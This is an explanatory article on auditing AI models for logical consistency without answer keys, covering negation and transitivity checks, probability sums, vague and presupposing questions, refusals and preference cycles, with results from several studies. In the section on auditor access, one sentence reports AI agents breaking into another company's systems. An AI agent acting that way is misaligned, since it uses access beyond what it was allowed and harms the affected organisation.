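# Sampling-based audits of logical consistency in AI models

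## What a consistency audit is

A consistency audit checks an AI model without needing to know the correct answers. The auditor asks the model logically related questions and checks whether its answers can all be true together. For example, the auditor might ask whether women will hold more than half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and then ask whether they will hold half or fewer in a separate conversation that includes nothing from the first. If the model answers no both times, its answers are inconsistent.

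The auditor can tell that one of the two "no" answers is wrong without knowing what the Senate will look like in 2035, because women will either hold more than half of the seats or they won't. Two "yes" answers would also be inconsistent, for the same reason. But the auditor can't tell which of the two answers is wrong. A model that gets both questions wrong also passes the test, because it gives one "yes" and one "no", just as a model that gets both right does.

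*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure of this kind in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, the model answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked separately whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, its stated reason was that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. An atlas shows that the second "no" is wrong. But an auditor can tell without an atlas that at least one of the answers is wrong, because one of the two places must be south of the other unless they lie on exactly the same latitude.

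### The general form

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this kind of test into a general form (the Senate pair above is adapted from one of theirs). They had in mind models that outperform people, such as chess engines. People can see that an engine wins its games, but they are in no position to grade its evaluation of a single board. The framework uses two relations, P and Q:

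if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) holds.

Here x₁ to xₙ are the questions and y₁ to yₙ are their true answers, which exist even if nobody knows them. A statement of this form is a consistency rule. The model f gives answers f(x₁) to f(xₙ), and the auditor checks whether they satisfy Q. A test is one group of related questions checked against one rule. A violation is a test in which the model's answers break Q.

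A violation means that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, because the true answers satisfy Q and the model's answers don't. The auditor has to be able to check that P holds among the questions and whether Q holds among the answers, but doesn't need to know any of the true answers.

A negation check uses two questions. P is the condition that the claim in x₂ is the exact negation of the claim in x₁, and Q is the condition that exactly one of the two answers is yes, which the true answers satisfy. If the model answers no to both questions, Q fails. The auditor then knows that exactly one of the model's answers is wrong, rather than at least one, because one true answer is yes and the other is no.

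A chain of three comparisons works the same way, with more room for error. Take three lakes, A, B and C, whose depths nobody has measured. The auditor asks whether A is deeper than B (x₁), whether B is deeper than C (x₂) and whether A is deeper than C (x₃). P holds if the three questions concern the same lakes and "deeper" refers to the same measure each time, such as maximum depth. If y₁ and y₂ are both yes, y₃ must also be yes, a property called transitivity. If y₁ and y₂ are both no, then A is no deeper than B and B is no deeper than C, so y₃ must be no. Q therefore rules out two of the eight possible sets of answers: (yes, yes, no) and (no, no, yes).

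A model that answers yes, yes, no has therefore given one or two wrong answers. All three can't be wrong, because the correct answers would then be no, no, yes, which is also impossible. The pattern no, no, yes is ruled out because any two depths can be compared. With a relation like "is an ancestor of", where two people may be unrelated, only yes, yes, no is impossible.

When a model answers with probabilities instead of yes or no, Q becomes an equation or an inequality. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. If one event implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. For example, a forecaster that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such rules,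 several of them about conditional probabilities.

Probabilities from a language model almost never add up exactly, so the auditor also has to set a tolerance. Fluri and colleagues counted a strong violation when the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. By that measure, GPT-4 failed on 10.9% of 175 pairs and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on 52.6%. Paleka and colleagues objected that a fixed tolerance treats forecasts of 50% and 60% the same as forecasts of 89% and 1%, because both sums miss 100% by ten points. They instead scored each test by the profit a bettor could lock in against the model's forecasts, which gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. They set the cut-off at the profit available from the 50% and 60% pair.

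### Access, population and violation rate

A consistency audit requires only that the auditor can send questions and read answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and contrast it with white-box access, where the auditor can also inspect and retrain the model's internals. Outside auditors often get only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats it as the minimum for a serious assessment and notes that even this is at the developer's discretion.

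How much access auditors should have is still disputed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies resist deeper access, citing trade secrets and privacy. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the three outside investigators could not even query the main model involved. In experiments, Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who swaps in false responses. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more for estimating how differently a model treats two groups. A consistency audit seems closer to the second task because it also estimates a quantity from many answers, but the experiments did not test one.

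Casper and colleagues make a more basic criticism of black-box work, that its results depend on which questions the evaluator happens to think of. Random sampling partly addresses this problem. Before asking anything, the auditor states an audit population, which is the set of possible tests and the probability of drawing each one. The auditor then draws a random sample from it. The auditor still chooses the population, but nobody picks tests from it because they look likely to fail or pass.

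An audit estimates the violation rate, which is the probability that a test drawn at random from the population is a violation. If the auditor draws n tests and counts k violations, the natural estimate is k/n. The result of each draw depends both on which test is drawn and on how the model answers, which can vary from run to run. For the river and salt flat pair, Gemini answered no to one question 99% of the time and to the other 63% of the time, so a test of this pair gets two noes about 62% of the time (0.99 × 0.63).

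A violation rate means little without the rule tested, the tolerance allowed and the population sampled. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, which rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). On 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where turning or mirroring the board should not change the rating, its ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of tests. They differed by more than 0.25 in only 0.6%. On 400,000 positions from a database of real games, where the test swapped the two players' sides, ratings differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4%.

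Some published percentages look like violation rates but are not. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?". Among the questions that a model had first answered correctly, it gave the same answer to both versions in 37% to 71% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%. Counting only those questions required an answer key and excluded nearly half of the questions for those two models. A consistency audit would also count a model that answers "Barcelona" both times, because it contradicts itself just as much as one that answers "Madrid" both times.

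Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions and flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. They flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or towards no. A plain count of contradictory answers would probably be higher.

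### The five steps of an audit

In outline, an audit runs as follows.

1. Choose the rule. The auditor writes down P and Q, and a tolerance if the answers are numbers.

2. Define the population. This can be a fixed list of tests or a procedure that generates them. Every filter changes it. Paleka and colleagues combined forecasting questions into groups and kept the combinations that a language model scored as most relevant to one another, so as to avoid asking about SpaceX's value on condition that Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. That is sensible, but the results then describe related questions and not arbitrary combinations.

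3. Draw tests at random, with the probabilities fixed in step 2. Tests that someone went looking for don't belong in the sample. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random drawing with a search program that bred chess positions to make Leela contradict itself, they found up to nine times as many failures, which is useful for finding faults and useless for estimating k/n.

4. Ask each question separately, in a fresh conversation. A model that can see both questions can fit its second answer to its first. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write out the opposite question and answer the two together, and its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%.

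5. Count violations. Somebody, or some program, has to turn free text into answers first, and the auditor should decide beforehand what to do with refusals and evasions. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model label each reply as yes, no or unknown. When they repeated the labelling for three models with a stronger judge, the two judges agreed on 99.3% of replies.

### Where the method comes from

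Software engineers faced the same problem before language models existed. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether a given output is correct, and many programs don't have one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking relations between several runs instead. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. It is hard to check that a path is the shortest, but if the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal that from y to x. The tester therefore runs the program in both directions, and if the two distances differ, the program has a bug.

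Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes the rule behind such a test as an input relation (P) that implies an output relation (Q). Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing for cases where the truth is beyond human knowledge, not just expensive to look up. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also includes the expensive cases, saying that testers of language models lack an oracle because outputs can be unknown, ambiguous or too costly to obtain.

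The technique is less reliable for language than for networks. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4 and two other language models, and the average failure rate was 18%. When they examined 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real. In many of the others, the program that rewrote the question had changed its meaning, so that P no longer held, or the two outputs were worded differently but both acceptable. The paper also acknowledges that an answer key catches more faults where one exists. Producing one takes a great deal of labelling, however.

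Chen and colleagues chose their follow-up runs to expose particular bugs they suspected. The idea of judging a large whole from a random sample comes from statistics. Computer scientists later built on it in property testing, which uses a small number of random queries to decide whether a huge object has a given property or is far from having it.

Chen and colleagues also discuss an earlier device, Manuel Blum's program checker, which is a program that verifies another program's output. An output the checker rejects is certainly incorrect, but one it accepts may still be wrong. A consistency audit has a similar asymmetry. The claim that a model is consistent under a rule covers every group of questions for which P holds, so one counterexample refutes it, provided that P really holds for those questions and the auditor has read the answers correctly. Passes only put an upper limit, at some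 confidence level, on how often the model fails on tests drawn from the audit population.

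## Excluded middle and non-contradiction in model answers

In a negation check, an auditor asks a model whether a statement A is true and then whether its negation, not-A, is true. If the model answers yes or no each time, there are four possible pairs of answers. The check requires exactly one "yes", a requirement that combines two laws of logic. The law of excluded middle is that either A or not-A is true, and the law of non-contradiction is that they are not both true.

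| Is A true? | Is not-A true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | passes |
| no | yes | passes |
| no | no | breaks excluded middle |
| yes | yes | breaks non-contradiction |

No pair breaks both laws. A model that rejects everything breaks excluded middle on every test, and a model that accepts everything breaks non-contradiction on every test. Both have a violation rate of 100% under the combined rule, so an auditor who reports only that figure can't tell readers which law a model breaks.

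Violations of excluded middle and non-contradiction can affect a program that uses the model's answers in different ways. Suppose a program removes a post if the model accepts "this post breaks the rules" and restores it if the model accepts "this post does not break the rules". If the model rejects both statements, violating excluded middle, the program does nothing, but if it accepts both, violating non-contradiction, the program removes the post and then restores it.

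Separate counts also need a separate yardstick, because each law is easier to satisfy by luck than the two together. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, rescale a model's score on a logical constraint so that chance earns 0 and perfect satisfaction earns 1:

(s − c) / (1 − c)

Here s is the model's score and c is the share of all possible answer patterns that satisfy the constraint. They apply this to the next-word predictions of pre-trained models, but the same arithmetic works for yes/no answers. Two of the four possible answer pairs contain exactly one "yes", so c is 0.5 for the combined rule. Three of the four satisfy excluded middle, and three satisfy non-contradiction, so c is 0.75 for either law alone, and a model that satisfies excluded middle in 75% of tests does no better than one that answers by coin flip.

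### The same laws for probabilities

For any two statements A and B, probability theory gives

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Now put not-A in place of B. Excluded middle makes P(A or not-A) equal to 1, and non-contradiction makes P(A and not-A) equal to 0, so

P(A) + P(not-A) = 1.

A sum below 1 conflicts with excluded middle, and a sum above 1 conflicts with non-contradiction.

The sum also shows which way a model leans when an auditor converts its probabilities to yes/no answers. If the auditor counts anything above 0.5 as a yes and anything below as a no, the probabilities behind two noes always add up to less than 1, and those behind two yeses to more than 1. But a sum other than 1 doesn't always mean two matching answers. A model that gives 0.90 to a statement and 0.02 to its negation has a sum of 0.92, but its answers are one yes and one no. A model that gives 0.49 to each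 rejects both, although its sum is only 0.02 short of 1. Yes/no counts therefore miss some real errors and exaggerate some trivial ones, so an auditor who has the probabilities should report the sums as well.

The mean absolute error shows how far the sums are from 1 on average, regardless of direction. The mean signed error shows whether they tend to be above or below 1, but errors in opposite directions cancel out.

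### Jev and Qwen3.8-27B

TypeSafe introduced Jev in September 2026. The model reads a description of a case and answers a yes/no question with a probability instead of text, so other software can act on the number directly. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether Jev's probabilities obey the complement rule, and put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, a language model whose weights anyone can download.

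Li and his co-authors used 160 items from two public datasets. In 100 of them, the task is to classify the relation of a hypothesis to a premise as entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true), contradiction (definitely false) or neutral (it might be either). In the other 60, the task is to decide whether passages on a biomedical research question support an affirmative, negative or inconclusive answer. For each of an item's three labels, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and, in a separate request, "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 negation pairs. Every question repeated the definitions of the labels and stated that exactly one of them applies.

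Qwen's probabilities were obtained in two ways. The first-token readout compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply. The verbalized readout uses the probability the model writes down for each answer when asked.

| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the sum | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean signed error | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
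| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Both statements rejected | 1 of 480 | 196 of 480 | 10 of 480 |
| Both statements accepted | 31 of 480 | 4 of 480 | 47 of 480 |

Jev came closest to the rule on average, and the confidence intervals for the three means don't overlap. A smaller share of Qwen's verbalized answers than of Jev's were off by more than 0.1, but those errors were large.

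Qwen's first-token answers show why the two laws need separate counts. They satisfied non-contradiction in 476 of the 480 pairs (99%) but excluded middle in only 284 (59%), well below the 75% expected from random guessing. The model leans strongly towards "no", but the combined rule hides this because its 280 passes (58%) are only slightly more than random guessing would give. For the label "entailment", the model's probabilities averaged 0.11 for the plain statement and 0.42 for the negated one, a sum of only 0.53.

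The verbalized readout showed the opposite tendency, even though the weights and questions were the same. A violation rate therefore depends on both the model and the method used to read its answers, and auditors have to report which method they used.

Confidence is one of several things other than inconsistency that could have produced the gap between Jev and Qwen. A model that answers close to 0 or 1 has little room to miss, so it can look more coherent than it is. Li and colleagues therefore picked out the 253 pairs in which Jev and the first-token readout gave probabilities within 0.10 of each other to "the label is X". On these pairs, Jev's mean error fell to 0.028 and Qwen's was still 0.257, so the gap stayed the same size.

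Another possible explanation is double negation. "The label is not contradiction" is awkward to parse, and a model might read it backwards. But excluding the labels "contradiction" and "negative" raised Qwen's error to 0.385, which means Qwen did better on the questions that looked most confusing. Jev's error fell slightly, to 0.057.

Variation between runs doesn't explain much either. A perfectly coherent model whose answers varied as much as Jev's from run to run would show an error of only about 0.013.

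The researchers also asked about each complement without the word "not", for example "Is it true that the label is either neutral or contradiction?". Exactly one of three labels applies, so a coherent model's answers to these questions must average 2/3, whatever the right labels are. Qwen's first-token answers averaged about 0.50 when the question contained "not" and about 0.43 when it listed the two other labels, so the word "not" isn't the main cause of its errors. Jev's errors came mostly from the plain questions about single labels. Its probabilities for these averaged 0.38 instead of the 0.33 that coherence requires, so an item's three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

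Jev's errors were also concentrated on pairs where its first answer was uncertain, averaging 0.142 where that answer was within 0.2 of 0.5 and 0.018 where it was at least 0.4 away. Qwen's first-token errors hardly shrank as its first answers became more certain. It often gave a probability near 0 to the statement that a label applied, but well under 1 to the statement that the label did not apply.

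Sensitivity to wording may explain part of this. Jev's answers to the two versions of the complement question differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation error, and the study didn't include paraphrases of the same question. The study also covers only one language model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Li and colleagues point to another comparison in which GPT-5 satisfied the complement rule almost perfectly, so Qwen's 196 double rejections are weak evidence about language models in general.

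### Opposites that are not negations

Li and colleagues could count every rejection of both labels as an error because their questions stated that exactly one label applies. Ordinary questions often don't guarantee this, so a model may be right to reject both.

In the simplest case, the auditor mistakes an opposite for a negation. "Entailment" and "contradiction" are opposites, but a neutral hypothesis is neither, so a model that rejects both labels may be correct. The same problem arises with the Senate question if the auditor asks whether women will hold more than half of the 100 seats and then whether they will hold fewer than half. Both answers should be no if women hold exactly 50. Fluri and colleagues avoided this by asking about "less than or equal to half".

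A model still makes an error if it accepts both "more than half" and "fewer than half", because women can't hold both more and fewer than half of the seats. With "at least half" and "at most half", accepting both may be right, because both are true at exactly 50 seats, but rejecting both is an error, because at least one must be true. An auditor can still use pairs like these if the audit tests only the law that applies to each pair.

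### Failed presuppositions

"Has he stopped smoking?" is harder because anyone who asks it takes for granted that he used to smoke, which linguists call a presupposition. Presuppositions usually survive negation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), so someone who says "he hasn't stopped smoking" also takes it for granted that he smoked. If he never smoked, a model that rejects both "he has stopped smoking" and "he has not stopped smoking" seems to have answered sensibly.

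Philosophers have argued about such cases for over a century, mostly using the example of the present king of France, who does not exist. *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* notes that "The king of France is bald" and "The king of France is not bald" have the form of a statement and its negation, yet we are not inclined to call either true. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that the first sentence is false because it includes the false claim that there is such a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that it is neither true nor false.

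When a model rejects both a statement and its negation, whether it has made an error can depend on the kind of negation. Linguists often distinguish two kinds. One preserves the presupposition, so the negation of "he has stopped smoking" means "he smoked and he still does". That isn't true of a man who never smoked, so the model can reject both without error. The other kind denies the presupposition, so the negation means "it's not so that he smoked and then stopped". That is true of a man who never smoked, so the model is wrong to reject it.

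An auditor can't reliably force the kind of negation that denies a presupposition by writing "it is not the case that he has stopped smoking". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Presupposition*, "is not" and "it is not the case that" don't correspond directly to the two kinds of negation, although there may be a tendency to use the longer form to deny a presupposition. People's reactions to failed presuppositions also vary from sentence to sentence. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* cites Strawson's observation that "The king of France is bald" strikes us as impossible to evaluate, while a claim that he is behind a particular door seems plainly false.

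It is safer for the auditor to state the background first ("He smoked every day until 2020") and then ask whether he has stopped since. If the background is in doubt, the auditor should ask "Did he ever smoke?" as a separate question.

### Vague words

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a man 1.8 metres in height as a borderline case, neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no measurement would settle the matter. Whether a model may reject both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" depends on which theory of vagueness is right.

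Epistemicists think "tall" has a sharp cut-off that nobody can know. On their view, one of the two statements is true, so one of the two "no" answers is wrong.

Supervaluationists think that the borderline statement has no truth value. They count a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making "tall" precise. "He is tall" is true on some of these and false on others, but "he is tall or he is not tall" is true on all of them. They therefore accept excluded middle while denying that either half of the sentence is true. An auditor could test for this by asking a third question, whether he is tall or not tall. A supervaluationist would accept "no" as an answer to each of the first two questions but not to the third.

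In many-valued theories, "he is tall" might be true to degree 0.5, in which case its negation is too. An "or" sentence is as true as its truer half, so "he is tall or he is not tall" is also true only to degree 0.5.

Subvaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on at least one way of making the vague word precise, where supervaluationists require every way, and as false if it is false on at least one. "The man is tall" and "the man is not tall" are then both true, so a model that accepts both statements is right. Some experiments suggest that people describe borderline cases as "both" about as readily as "neither", and a model trained on human writing may well have picked up both habits.

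An AI audit can avoid this dispute, without settling it, by asking about a number. "Is he at least 1.85 metres tall?" has an exact negation on every theory. Using a number also avoids an objection that contextualists could raise. They think the standard for "tall" shifts with the conversation. An audit asks its two questions in separate conversations, so the model might apply a stricter standard in one of them, and then its answers would not contradict each other.

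### "Cannot be determined"

A model may also answer that a question can't be settled. If it says this about both A and not-A, it has broken neither law, because it hasn't said which one is true. A program that converts "cannot be determined" into "no" would wrongly record a violation of excluded middle.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, distinguish lack of evidence from falsity by asking a model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. The four possible outcomes correspond to the values of Belnap–Dunn logic, which records truth and falsity independently. *Free Quantification in Four-Valued and Fuzzy Bilattice-Valued Logics* (2023) writes these values as pairs: ⟨1,0⟩ for true only, ⟨0,1⟩ for false only, ⟨0,0⟩ for neither and ⟨1,1⟩ for both.

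In one example, a model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. Answering "cannot" to both questions is not an error. But if a model answers that it has verified a claim and also that it has refuted it, at least one of those answers is wrong.

Allen and colleagues found that model families failed in very different ways. On claims drawn from a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-4o and its smaller version answered that they could both verify and refute 59.0% of claims, and that they could do neither for 0.1%. For two Claude 3.5 models, the figures were 19.6% and 30.4%. These models are old now, but the pattern is another reason to count "both" and "neither" answers separately, because a lack of knowledge may explain a large share of "neither" answers but can't explain a large share of "both" answers.

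### What a "no" means

Much of the trouble with these cases arises because "no" can mean either "that is false" or merely "I don't accept that". Some logicians build this difference into their systems. *Notion of validity for the bilateral classical logic* (2023) credits Ian Rumfitt with the best-known version, which treats denying a statement as a distinct act alongside affirming it. According to *On the Definability of Strong Negation in Bilateral Logics* (2026), asserting a sentence is correct if it is true, and denying it is correct if it is false.

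In theories that allow truth-value gaps, a statement such as "he is tall" can be neither true nor false, in which case the same holds for its negation. A model that answers "no" to both is then right if it means "I don't accept that", but wrong if it means "that is false", because neither statement is false.

Supervaluationists, who combine gaps with excluded middle, also face a serious objection. It seems obvious that "he is tall" is true if and only if he is tall. But then, if he is either tall or not tall, either "he is tall" or "he is not tall" is true, and there is no gap. Supervaluationists have to give up something, and critics such as Timothy Williamson think they give up too much.

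Constructive logic, also known as intuitionist logic, goes back to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. A constructivist asserts "A or B" only with a way to prove A or a way to prove B, and so doesn't assert "A or not-A" for a conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted. The constructivist can say that neither A nor not-A has been proved, but can't call both false without contradiction. In constructive logic, calling A false asserts not-A, and calling not-A false asserts not-not-A, which contradicts not-A.

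So if "no" means "false", answering "no" to both a statement and its negation is an error for classical logicians, gap theorists and constructivists. Of the views above, only subvaluationism allows a borderline statement and its negation to both be false (as well as true).

For a fair test, the auditor can tell the model to answer "no" only if the statement is false, and offer a separate answer for statements that are neither true nor false or that the model can't settle. The question should contain the exact complement, state its presuppositions, and replace any vague word with a number. Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" because English speakers can hear "Is the label not X?" as a leading question. They also renamed the biomedical dataset's original answers of yes, no and maybe to avoid asking "Is the label not no?".

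Some questions will fail these conditions however the auditor words them, and the audit should drop them. Dropping them narrows the audit population, but the remaining violations are real errors. Fluri and colleagues likewise chose rules that always hold over rules that would have caught more faults.

### Refusals

Offering a third answer creates a new problem, because a model that refuses every question never breaks a law. Suppose an auditor puts 1,000 negation pairs to two models. One answers both questions in only 400 pairs and breaks a law in 40 of them. The other answers everything and breaks a law in 60 pairs. The first model's violation rate is lower than the second's across all pairs (4% against 6%) but higher across the pairs it answered (10% against 6%). Readers need the number of refusals to interpret these rates. If the first model had been forced to answer every question, its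 violation rate across all pairs could have been anywhere from 4% to 64%, assuming its answers to the 400 complete pairs stayed the same.

Allen and colleagues' method gives a verdict on a claim only when the model can verify it but not refute it, or refute it but not verify it. For the larger models on the short factual questions, this raised the accuracy score (macro-F1, which weights true and false claims equally) from 0.657 to 0.736. But the method gave a verdict on only 58.4% of the claims, while a plain true-or-false question produced one every time. They attribute the higher score to the claims the method left out.

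A model may also decline only one question in a pair, accepting A but answering that not-A can't be determined. This breaks neither law, but the answers don't fit together, since anyone who accepts A has grounds to reject not-A. The auditor should count these pairs separately from those where the model declined both questions.

Forbidding refusals doesn't solve the problem either. Allen and colleagues told their models to end each reply with one of two fixed phrases, and all 14,400 replies did so. A model with no basis for choosing must still pick one, and its guess appears in the results as a pass or a violation.

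A model with a low refusal rate can also still give uninformative answers. Li and colleagues describe a model that gives a probability of 1/3 to every statement of the form "the label is X" and 2/3 to every complement. It answers every question and satisfies every rule in their study, but its answers give no information about the items. To check that Jev wasn't doing something similar, they compared the label it rated most likely with the reference label. The two matched for 63.8% of items, against 56.3% for Qwen's first-token readout, but this comparison required an answer key.

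## Transitivity in implications and preferences

Two consistency rules are called "transitivity". Under the rule for implications, a model that accepts "A implies B" and "B implies C" must also accept "A implies C". Under the rule for preferences, a model that ranks A over B and B over C must also rank A over C. A model that breaks the implication rule has made a mistake, because implications are true or false and the true ones obey the rule. Preferences may have no true answers, so it is less clear what to conclude when a model breaks the preference rule.

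### When the implication rule applies

The implication rule restricts a model's answers only if the model accepts both premises. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked language models about triples such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". Being a blackbird implies being a bird, which implies having wings, so the first two statements imply the third. A model passed if it accepted all three and failed if it accepted the first two but rejected the third. Ward and colleagues left out all other triples, because a model that denies that birds have wings doesn't contradict itself by denying that blackbirds do.

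This condition reduces the number of usable triples. If a model accepts each premise 70% of the time, independently of the other, an auditor who draws 1,000 triples can use about 490. Getting 500 usable triples would take about 1,020 draws, or about 1,390 if the model accepts each premise only 60% of the time. The auditor can save queries by asking about the premises first and skipping the conclusion if the model rejects either.

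The condition also changes what the violation rate means. Three yes/no answers can form eight patterns, and only one (yes, yes, no) breaks the rule. A model that answers by coin toss therefore fails on 12.5% of all triples, but on 50% of those where it accepts both premises. The usable triples also depend on the model's answers, so two models that start from the same draw end up with different samples. A model that accepts only the most obvious premises may face only easy tests. An auditor who compares two models should therefore also report their violation rates on the triples whose premises both models accepted.

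The lake example in the first section didn't have this problem because its rule also forbids the pattern no, no, yes. The test therefore includes every triple, and a model that answers by coin toss fails 25% of the time.

### Transitivity in ProbCT

ProbCT, a test suite that Richardson and colleagues introduced in September 2026, includes transitivity among its five tasks. Each transitivity test joins two links from a database of categories. For example, "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "Every dog is a mammal" imply "A Golden Retriever is a mammal". The researchers generated 2,000 tests and had a language model remove those that were ungrammatical, ambiguous, obscure or false, which left 1,091. Two people checked a sample and approved every transitivity test in it that the filter had kept. The method requires the tested word to be a single token (a unit of text that a model processes), so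 the final sets contained 486 tests for the Gemma 3 models and 307 each for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

The models didn't answer yes or no. Richardson and colleagues took the probability that a model gave to a word such as "mammal" as the next word of the sentence, and rescaled it to estimate whether the model treats that word as an acceptable continuation. If the rescaled probabilities are p₁ and p₂ for the premises and p₃ for the conclusion, the model's score on the test is

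1 − p₁p₂(1 − p₃).

If the three answers are independent and each is yes with probability 0.5, the probability of avoiding the pattern yes, yes, no is 7/8. A model passes a test if it scores higher than 7/8.

| Model | Passes the transitivity rule | Passes when all three statements must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 81.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 40.4% | 45.1% |
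| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 52.7% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 76.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 56.4% | 59.6% |

In all three families, the largest model passed the transitivity rule less often than the smallest. This does not mean that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma has a violation rate of 59.6%, because a model can fail the rule while favouring both premises and the conclusion. For example, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.9 to each premise and 0.8 to the conclusion scores 0.838 and fails. A model that assigns 0.1 and 0.6 to the premises and 0.1 to the conclusion scores 0.946 and passes, although a yes/no audit would exclude the triple because the model rejects the first premise.

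Small models seem to have benefited from passes of the second kind. The smallest Gemma's probabilities averaged 0.48 and 0.64 for the premises and 0.64 for the conclusion. The largest Gemma's averaged 0.64 and 0.72 for the premises but only 0.40 for the conclusion. An example from a related task suggests why. After "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", the smallest Gemma gave "flea" a rescaled probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, while the largest gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. The largest model favored the more specific word, so its low probability for "insect" doesn't mean it would classify "a flea is an insect" as false.

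Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The last column of the table supports this warning with results from a stricter test, which requires all three true statements to hold, so a model can't pass by rejecting the premises. On that test, the largest Gemma and Qwen3 models did slightly better than the smallest, though Llama still got worse with size. However, the stricter test needs an answer key, and a consistency audit is meant to work without one.

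Passing the plain transitivity rule is also weak evidence of consistency, because seven out of eight answer patterns satisfy it. Richardson and colleagues measure how informative a constraint is by the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of answer patterns that satisfy it. By this measure, transitivity provides 0.19 bits, while the negation rule, which half of the patterns satisfy, provides 1 bit.

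### Why three options are enough

In a preference test, a model chooses between options two at a time. If it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the three options fits them. Cycles can be longer, and with 50 options there are too many possible cycles to check one by one. But if the model compares every pair and always picks one of the two, the auditor only has to check triples, because any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three.

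In a cycle of four or more options, the model prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on, and it prefers the last option to X₁. The explanation depends on how the model compared X₁ with X₃.

- If it chose X₃, then X₁ over X₂, X₂ over X₃ and X₃ over X₁ is a cycle of three.
- If it chose X₁, the auditor can drop X₂ and go straight from X₁ to X₃. This leaves a cycle with one option fewer.

In the second case the auditor repeats the step with the shorter cycle. Each repeat either finds a cycle of three or removes another option, so the process must end with a cycle of three.

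So if every triple passes, the choices form a complete ranking. With no cycles, some option must be unbeaten, because otherwise the auditor could keep moving from each option to one that beat it and would eventually revisit an option. The unbeaten option ranks first, and repeating this step with the remaining options fills in the rest of the ranking.

A random sample of triples can miss a cycle. Suppose a model's preferences among 50 options follow a single ranking, except that it prefers the bottom option to the top one. Then 48 of the 19,600 triples are cycles, and a random sample of 100 triples misses all 48 about 78% of the time.

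### When some pairs have no answer

The proof fails if the auditor skips comparisons. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and nobody asks it to compare A with C or B with D. Four triples are possible:

| Triple | Missing comparison |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A–C |
| A, B, D | B–D |
| A, C, D | A–C |
| B, C, D | B–D |

No triple has all three of its comparisons, so none fails, even though no ranking fits the four answers. Asking the model to compare A and C is enough to expose the problem. If it prefers A, then A, C and D form a cycle, and if it prefers C, then A, B and C do.

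Checking triples can also miss inconsistencies in implications. A model might accept that A implies B, B implies C and C implies D but reject that A implies D. If the auditor never asks whether A implies C or B implies D, no triple contains both premises and their conclusion.

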